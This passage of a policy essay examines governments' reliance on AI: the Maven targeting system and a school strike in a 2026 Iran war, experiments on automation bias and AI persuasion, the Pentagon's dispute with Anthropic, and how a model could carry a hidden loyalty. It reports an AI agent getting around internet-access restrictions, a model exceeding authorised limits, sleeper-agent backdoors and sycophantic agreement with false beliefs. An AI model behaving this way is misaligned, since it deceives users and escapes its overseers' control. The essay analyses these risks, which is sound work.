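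The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that, during the preparations, Maven, together with Anthropic's AI model Claude, produced hundreds of possible targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also analysed the results of strikes. In the terms of the imaginary ministry, it supplied information, options and at least part of the verification.

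US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon's chief AI officer credits Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan cites a general's estimate that AI cut the time it took to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which made the crews safer.

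Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*. The events in the city of Minab on the first day of the war show how much can go wrong even when humans make those decisions.

A US missile hit a school in Minab. Reported death tolls range from about 120 to 175, and most of the dead were children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed it as a military site. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed some of the changes by 2019, but had recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

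The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about it comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays their account, some staff at the command that carried out the strike expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. With Maven, much of the work of preparing target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier wars. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

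People had failed to update the record, and none of this reporting establishes that an AI system decided to attack a school or that a slower process using the same database would have spared it. The officials' account suggests that staff trusted the system to do a check that its supplier says it was not meant to do, which would mean that nobody was doing it.

The speed of the campaign doesn't fully explain this. Reviewing 1,000 targets for an hour each would have taken 125 people one eight-hour day. The US military could surely have arranged that before a war it chose to start. But a reviewer who spent that hour on the same database would have found the same military compound. Reviewers needed information from another source, such as the analyst's note or a recent photograph.

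Commanders can't reverse a strike, so they have to correct any errors in the target list beforehand. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. It may well prevent another strike like the one at Minab. But it also moves more of the checking into the system that prepares the targets, which could miss the same error at both stages.

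The Pentagon would find Maven hard to replace. According to Harper, the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. The Pentagon's AI chief says the system has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). After a dispute with Anthropic, Trump ordered agencies to stop using its technology hours before the bombing began, but he gave them six months to remove it, and the military went on using Claude in the war. A person familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that the Pentagon had become heavily dependent on the system.

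That is one anonymous judgement, and the United States fought wars for a long time without Maven. It could presumably do so again if commanders accepted fewer strikes and slower warnings for their aircrews. Few commanders would want that during a war, so in practice Maven is the closest case here to dependence.

Nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that former officials thought the AI targeting systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told him that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. The systems' task was to produce as many valuable targets as possible, not to assess whether hitting them would win the war.

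Leaders mistook destruction for progress in war long before AI, for example by counting enemy dead in Vietnam. Maven could make that mistake more tempting because it gives a president an impressive number of destroyed targets every day. O'Connor's report doesn't show that those figures persuaded Trump to start or continue the war, but if they did, Maven influenced his decision without giving him any bad advice.

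### Staff cuts and automation

Staff cuts can make an AI system harder to replace, as they did in the imaginary ministry. But a government that has cut staff may have stopped doing their work or left it to the remaining employees, rather than giving it to AI.

Savage Minds' commentary *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* reports that the General Services Administration, which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, lost nearly 40 percent of its staff after October 2024 and then, in April, announced plans to automate 1 million hours of work a year. Official staffing tables would be better evidence than a commentary. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that AI replaced the people who left.

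A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so a million hours is the work of about 500 people. If those 500 were all the staff who left, the agency would have started with only about 1,250 employees, but it had many thousands. Most of the lost work must therefore have gone to other people or stopped. The agency also announced the automation as a plan, after it had made the cuts. No one could judge how far the agency had come to rely on AI unless it reported separately how many posts it had cut, how much of their work software was now doing, and which tasks it had dropped.

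British figures are mostly estimates of savings. The government thinks that using Consult everywhere could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year, roughly the work of 340 people. That estimate doesn't represent actual job losses. It may also overstate the work saved, because without Consult officials might have read the letters less carefully or asked for fewer of them.

According to Dunn, a cabinet minister spoke in 2025 of a £45 billion "jackpot" in savings for the public sector. But Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised the government on AI, had already said that government had no ready-made gaps for AI to fill, and that finding such savings would mean dismantling and rebuilding parts of the state. If he is right, a government that only adds AI to its existing offices will save much less than it hopes.

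The Pentagon cut staff from its civilian harm mitigation teams, whose work Maven was not doing. These teams study where civilians live and work near a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. No team member had reviewed the Minab site before the strike, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed the cuts among its causes.

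## What experiments show about deference and persuasion

The military staff who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence may have shown automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists studied this bias long before chatbots existed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms: errors of commission, when people act on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they do nothing because the machine gave no warning.

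People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew didn't believe it.

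An official keeps effective control if she follows good advice and rejects bad advice, however often she agrees with the AI. News reports rarely show whether she can tell good advice from bad, because nobody knows what she would have decided if the advice had been different. Researchers can test this by giving right advice to some people and wrong advice on the same problem to similar people.

### Following wrong advice

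*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) reports that a Turkish debt enforcement office preferred a language model's calculation of the rent to undisputed documents. This single case doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

French and Italian researchers tested ordinary people on difficult questions that they were free to leave unanswered. According to the OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, people's willingness to admit ignorance fell from 44 to 3 percent when they relied on AI answers. Their accuracy fell from 27 to 9 percent, while their confidence more than doubled. NeuronFeed's *AI advice eliminates human willingness to say I don't know* reports that the five experiments had 3,132 participants and that it made no difference whether people asked for the advice or just saw it on the screen.

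The researchers used a model that was usually wrong on these questions, so that nobody could explain the result as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants may have had good experiences with other AI systems and little reason to expect this one to be so bad. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that paying participants for correct answers raised accuracy from 9 to 16 percent and willingness to admit ignorance from 3 to 8 percent, both still far below the levels without AI. For a minister, becoming less willing to say "I don't know" may matter more than getting answers wrong, because a minister who knows that she doesn't know will ask somebody else.

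*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 people whose jobs are closer to government work. They were caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help poor households apply for food stamps, and they had about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so that some caseworkers saw suggestions that were right 53 percent of the time and others saw only correct ones.

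Caseworkers who worked alone answered 49 percent of the questions correctly. Those with the least accurate chatbots (53 to 73 percent) averaged 57 percent, and those with the most accurate (96 to 100 percent) averaged 76 percent. But on the questions that caseworkers found easiest without help, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct answers by two thirds.

The same caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65 percent, when they could have scored 100 by copying it. Those without a chatbot scored only 22 percent, so the advice helped, but the missed answers suggest that caseworkers often couldn't tell which advice to trust.

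The caseworkers would probably be less helpless at work than they were in the experiment, because the researchers asked them not to look anything up. More than a third also failed an attention-check question, although those who failed did not score significantly differently from the rest. And these caseworkers advise applicants, while government staff decide who gets the money.

Government staff make many mistakes without AI. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites an estimate that 44 percent of food stamp denials are incorrect. An office with that record could adopt a mediocre chatbot and make fewer mistakes overall. But some of the remaining mistakes would affect different people, including applicants whose cases staff used to find easy.

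Officials can check an AI system's advice more easily if the system shows its sources. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a tool for courts that have to decide whether to rule against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. It compares the case with each legal requirement and cites the documents behind its recommendation. The tool helped most with requirements that involved a lot of searching through documents, where reviewers made up to 62 percent fewer errors and saved up to 34 percent of their time. A reviewer can quickly look up a date on a cited page, but citations would help much less with a revenue forecast.

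### Soldiers and police who doubt the machine

Officials don't always defer to algorithms. In experiments done before chatbots were widespread, participants evaluated teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. Whatever the source, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and did not find this difference. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

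*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic imitation of a crime prediction system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference. Officers like these could catch some of a faulty system's mistakes, but they would also ignore a good system when it contradicted their prejudices.

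Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were less than half as likely to make an automation-bias error, according to Defense One (2026), and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. West Point teaches cadets about AI, which may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets they invited completed the survey, which took about 12 minutes, and none had yet served as an officer.

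*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to real targeting, with two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel worked with a replica of an AI system that the military uses to choose targets. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiments found strong evidence of aversion to the system, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Adding features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion. That would help if the system was right, but a convincing explanation of a wrong recommendation could lead to worse decisions.

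The Australian Army Research Centre also found that people in realistic battlefield simulations may disregard an AI system's output. These military results count against the idea that people automatically obey machines. However, participants in an experiment know that someone is studying their judgement, and taking too long to decide does not put lives at risk.

Participants in these experiments also haven't spent years with a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, an official who reviews 20 cases a day would encounter a mistake about once every 50 working days and get little practice at noticing mistakes. An experiment that reproduced her situation would need about 1,000 cases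 per participant to include one mistake.

An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) separates AI's effect on how people respond to a recommendation from its effect on how many targets an army can attack and how fast. Even careful reviewers can do more harm if they have more to review. If they wrongly approve one target in a hundred, an army that strikes ten targets a day makes a mistake about every ten days. At 340 targets a day, the average rate in the Iran campaign, it would make three or four mistakes a day.

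### When the adviser argues for something

In most of these experiments, the machine only made a recommendation, but chatbots can also argue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. The UK government's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, funded the study.

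In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people's ratings than the neutral chat did.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
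| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI systems | Instructions to persuade with information | About 12.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

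The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more. They answered in less than a second with nearly 300 words, while the coached debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems' lead over the debaters disappeared. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for a restricted one. The number of claims predicted how much people changed their views, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. People hardly noticed when a partner's claims were false.

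In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the neutral chat, while an AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

Much of the persuasive effect wore off. In follow-ups five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

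A minister differs from these participants in several ways. She knows more about policy than most people, and AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew the issue well (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). She has opponents who will argue the other side, whereas each participant talked to one persuader at a time. She may also have made promises to her voters or her party that she can't easily break, even when she hears a good argument for doing so.

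An official who still has staff can ask them to check what an AI system tells her. At five minutes a claim, one person would need about three hours to check 37 claims from a 14-minute conversation. A minister preparing a law over several months would have time for that, and much of the conversation's persuasive effect would have faded by the time she decided. A president who has to approve a military operation the same evening would decide while the effect was strongest and before anyone had checked the claims. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry about urgent decisions than about slow ones, although none of them tested officials making either kind.

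Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't study people who consult the same adviser every day. Their participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and nobody told them whether their partner was human. A minister would know that her adviser was a machine, which might make her more careful, or more trusting if its past advice had been good.

Warning people about an adviser's interests may not protect them. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds, one plainly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30. The chatbots were just as effective when the researchers presented them as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Paid human advisers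 had a weaker effect. A finance minister would have experts to compare the two funds, but many of her choices have no plainly better option.

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people who talked to a politically biased model shifted their decisions about public spending towards its bias, whatever their own party, and mostly didn't notice.

### Flattery

A system can also mislead people by agreeing with them. *Who's in Charge?*, a study largely by Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's own assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers have outside affiliations. They looked for conversations that might leave a person with false beliefs or with value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. The researchers call this the potential for disempowerment because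 they usually couldn't see what people did after the conversation ended.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might have seriously distorted someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. When the researchers included moderate cases of all three kinds, the rate was below 1 percent for software development, about 5 percent for society and culture, and about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle.

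When Claude contributed to distorted beliefs, it usually did so by confirming what people already thought, and seldom by inventing facts. Some people asked whether strangers were spying on them, and Claude emphatically agreed. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average, so training on such ratings could encourage flattery. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts written to invite such behaviour. Choosing the answers it scored highest had little effect on the behaviour.

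Anthropic could study conversations that no outsider could see, but it had a commercial interest in finding few problems. It published its instructions for classifying conversations, so other companies could repeat the study on their own products. Claude classified the conversations, and its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. That is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

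The figures don't measure how often officials receive this kind of flattery, because the conversations came from consumers, and the most serious ones often involved people in personal crises. But officials may be easy to flatter for other reasons. The Dutch police officers trusted advice that confirmed their intuition, and a system trained on approval will tend to provide it. When South Korea's president and his opponents each got the answer they wanted from Gemini, the public could compare the two answers. When a minister asks leading questions in private, the system may only give her better arguments for her own opinion, and the public can't make that comparison.

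The researchers' definition also leaves out what a person is still able to do, which matters for political power. It covers only what happens to the person in a given situation. A minister who could no longer judge a budget herself would not count as disempowered if her AI system had so far told her the truth and carried out her wishes, even though she would have lost part of her effective control.

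### From one decision to years of reliance

In the largest experiment on working officials, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 of Pakistan's trial judges, about half the total, into three groups. The first group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law instead of that training, and the third received only the general course.

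Judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as judges who had access to it without that training. They asked it fewer open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are hard to spot, and more often asked it to improve or summarise text. A court district with a typical share of these judges resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 percent. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of the judges' writing did not seem to decline.

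These results are encouraging, especially since The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that the tool ran on GPT-4, an already old model. But the researchers measured the courts' output, and appeals are an incomplete measure of mistakes. Someone who loses a case because the judge relied on a bad summary may not know it, or may be unable to afford an appeal. Unlike the experiment with caseworkers, the trial also didn't compare how judges responded to right and wrong advice.

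None of these experiments took the assistant away after long use to test whether people had become worse at the work. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* argues that lawyers who habitually delegate routine tasks lose their skill in legal reasoning. This is plausible, but a convincing test would have to compare the same kind of work with and without the system. Pakistan's courts could run one by asking a random group of JudgeGPT users, two years after they started, to work without it for a month, and comparing them with judges who never had it. This comparison would be impossible if every judge received the assistant in the meantime. The test would also miss young lawyers who had never learned to work without AI.

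The experiments suggest that, in a single decision, people are likely to follow wrong advice when they know little about the subject and can't check the advice, and that an AI system that argues at length can sway them more than a skilled person can. Training and serious consequences may make people more careful, sometimes so careful that they reject good advice.

A ministry can become dependent on AI through its hiring and its laws, even if everyone in it handles each piece of advice well. Experiments on individuals can't detect this, because the researchers assign the participants' jobs and don't change them.

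A government could study institutions directly by giving AI systems to some ministries and not others. But a country with 20 ministries could compare only ten with ten, and it would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if the average ministry in one group did better than about nine out of ten in the other. If the effects took eight years to appear, as they did in the imaginary finance ministry, the government would also have replaced the AI systems several times before it had the results.

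## Dependence on the system and dependence on its supplier

Whenever a government replaces an AI system, its officials may start getting different advice without knowing why. Suppose a tax ministry uses an AI model to choose 1,000 companies to audit each year, and about 300 of them are usually large. The supplier then delivers an updated model, and the next list includes only 180 large companies.

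The update may simply have improved the model, if audits of large companies recover less money than the ministry thought. Otherwise there are three possible explanations:

- The system's own dispositions are behind the change. In training, the new model picked up a preference for cases that close quickly, which nobody intended, and small companies settle sooner.
- The supplier is behind it. It trained the model to be slower to suspect large companies, which are also its best customers.
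- Another official is behind it. In the week of the update, the head of the tax office rewrote the model's standing instructions to favour cheap audits.

The minister sees the same list, with a sensible reason beside each name, however the change came about. If the head of the tax office made the change, she can reverse it herself, but if the supplier made it, she would have to negotiate. If nobody intended it, even the supplier may not know how to undo it.

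Her staff could run the old and new models on the same tax files, each with the old and the new instructions. If the old model also picks about 180 large companies with the new instructions, the instructions caused the drop. If the new model picks about 180 even with the old instructions, the update caused it. It may also be that neither makes much difference alone, but together they cause the drop because the new model follows instructions more literally. In that case, the head of the tax office may never have wanted such a large change, and the supplier may consider the new model an improvement.

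This test only works if the ministry has kept the old model and a record of its instructions. It also can't show what the supplier intended, because a deliberate preference and an accidental one can look alike in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To find out, the ministry would need the supplier's training records or one of its employees willing to talk. A fall from 300 to 180 is easy to notice, but if the new model left out only three companies, all belonging to the supplier's largest shareholder, the list would look normal.

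### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can also limit officials openly, through the terms on which they provide a model. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude in ways its ordinary customers could not, including for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms for about two years, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200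 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He called its concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them would hold a veto over it. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a category that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat Claude as essential rather than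 too dangerous to use.

Amodei refused. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were beyond what AI could do safely. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. But he also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

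### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo that justified the label. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But according to evidence that the government did not dispute in court, once a copy of Claude is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what people ask it. Updating it requires installing a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first.

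The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Judges at an appeals court hearing in May distinguished less clearly between the system and its supplier. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These are reasons to be careful with any supplier's model, but they don't justify excluding one company unless its models are less predictable than others or the company itself is less trustworthy.

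A supplier can limit officials through how it trains its model as well as through its terms. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests because of safeguards Anthropic had designed for other customers. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice.

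### How the courts ruled

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled mostly for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech, and had given it no chance to answer the accusations beforehand. She also found no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

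By then, government lawyers had backed away from Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company. They told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the day after Lin's August ruling that the government was expected to appeal.

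The federal appeals court in Washington heard the other case. In April it refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision because it did not want judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the government under a 2018 procurement law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

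Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. In their view, the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

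Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own work and from the work contractors do for it, but the September ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using the model.

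### Who depended on whom?

The government could do Anthropic serious damage. The company told Lin's court that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. A supplier in this position has good reason to give in, and others that watched the dispute may give in before anyone threatens them.

Some government offices gave up Claude quickly. The federal personnel office blocked it the same day, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. Either these offices could easily replace Claude or they did not yet rely on it.

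The Pentagon found it harder to stop using Claude, and went on using it in the war with Iran. On 5 March its chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, but the removal was apparently still under way when the appeals court ruled 204 days later. Lin's order in March may explain some of the delay, although it did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk, Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

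This suggests that Claude was hard to replace, at least during a war, but the Pentagon may still have been able to manage without it. The department may have wanted the best available model while having an acceptable substitute. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth broke with Anthropic.

The Pentagon probably depended more on having a model of this kind than on Anthropic. If every capable supplier had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, force a company to drop them, build a model himself or do without one. His threat to switch suppliers was credible because other companies had not insisted on those limits.

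The Pentagon also held copies of Claude that Anthropic couldn't switch off, so the company could withhold only later versions and its help in using them. Losing those would matter little in the first month, but much more after several years if an enemy had newer models by then.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over its lawful uses. The worry is reasonable even if the supplier has good intentions, because voters can't remove its chief executive and its policies may change with its owners.

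However, Anthropic's limits restrained officials in roughly the way soldiers and civil servants do when they refuse an order. The limits reduced the Pentagon's effective control, but they may also have protected the public from surveillance. Congress could settle the matter by writing such limits into law, so that "all lawful uses" would exclude mass surveillance and the public would not have to rely on a company to refuse.

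### When a supplier withholds a model

Two decisions OpenAI made in September 2026 show how a supplier can limit what is available without any dispute with a customer. After an AI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, the company said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools such as web search (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

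Both decisions were probably sensible, and most governments would rather wait than use a model that exceeds its authority. But a ministry that had counted on the new model for its next budget would have had no say. A similar decision could also take away a system that a ministry already relies on, if the model runs on the supplier's computers. That ministry would be in a weaker position than the Pentagon, which had its own copies.

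Officials outside the United States also have the problem that their suppliers answer to a foreign government. Dunn asked almost everyone he interviewed about AI in the British government whether it was paranoid to worry about handing power to American and Chinese models. Even the most enthusiastic advocates of AI called the worry reasonable. One person who had worked on the government's use of AI at the highest level described a struggle between the engineers who build the models, the people who own them and the politicians who want to control them.

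Most of the people Dunn interviewed were anonymous, and their agreement that the worry is reasonable doesn't show that foreign models have changed a British decision. The Pentagon dispute is stronger evidence for the worry. If an American defence secretary can threaten to force a company to change its terms at home, a successor could press it to change what it offers abroad. Britain could cancel its contracts with an American supplier, but it has far less power than Washington to punish one.

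### Secret loyalty

The poisoned model the Pentagon fears resembles one with what Forethought calls a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent user. The tax ministry's model would have a secret loyalty if it spared the three companies because it secretly served their owner. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought worries mainly about the leaders of AI companies, who could build such loyalties into systems that governments and armies later use.

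A secret loyalty could outlast the model that first had it. AI companies increasingly use their existing models to help build new ones, and a secretly loyal model could use that work to give its successor the same loyalty. If people did less of this work, fewer of them would be able to notice. A government might then replace its model every year and test each new version without ever getting rid of the loyalty.

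Regular replacement also gives inspectors more chances to discover a secret loyalty. If they miss it 30 percent of the time and each inspection is independent, the chance of missing it in three successive models is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. But inspectors who use the same tests each time will probably miss it for the same reason, so the chance could be close to 30 percent. Using an earlier model to help inspect a later one could also make them more likely to miss it in the later one.

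The evidence on detection comes mostly from models in which researchers deliberately hid something. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues found that standard safety training did not reliably remove hidden behaviour from such models. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had more encouraging results in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), where three of the four teams investigating a model with a concealed goal discovered it. The fourth team could question the model but could not examine its parameters or training data.

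A government that only rents access to a model is in the fourth team's position. Even with full access, it might do worse than the other three teams, which knew there was something to find and didn't face a developer determined to defeat them. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude on tasks like those it will be used for, and in court the government offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. But they might not reveal a secret loyalty, because, like spot checks of a minister's decisions, they could easily miss something a model does only rarely.

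### Several suppliers, state-owned models and open weights

A government that buys from several suppliers depends less on the terms of any one of them and loses less if one withdraws. If each of two suppliers had a 5 percent chance of withdrawing in a given year, for unrelated reasons, both would withdraw in the same year once in 400 years on average. But the reasons might be related, since the same foreign government could order both to stop, or both might rent computers from the same company.

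The replacement supplier also has to be ready. Anthropic's security clearance for secret work took 18 months, so a supplier that had not started the clearance process would be little help in a crisis. A ministry could keep a second supplier ready by giving it a fifth of the work, but the ministry would have to pay for testing and maintaining both systems.

A second model would help the tax ministry investigate its audit list too. If the other supplier's model still recommended about 300 large companies from the same files, the ministry would have reason to examine the update more closely. Agreement between the models would be less informative, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Buying from several suppliers also does not stop an official from giving all the models the same biased instructions.

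A government could instead build and run its own model. No company could then change the terms or withdraw the model, and inspectors could examine the training records. But training could still give the model preferences that nobody intended. Ministers would also depend on the state's engineers and on whoever manages them. A president who controlled the training of the state's only model could more easily create an AI workforce loyal only to him.

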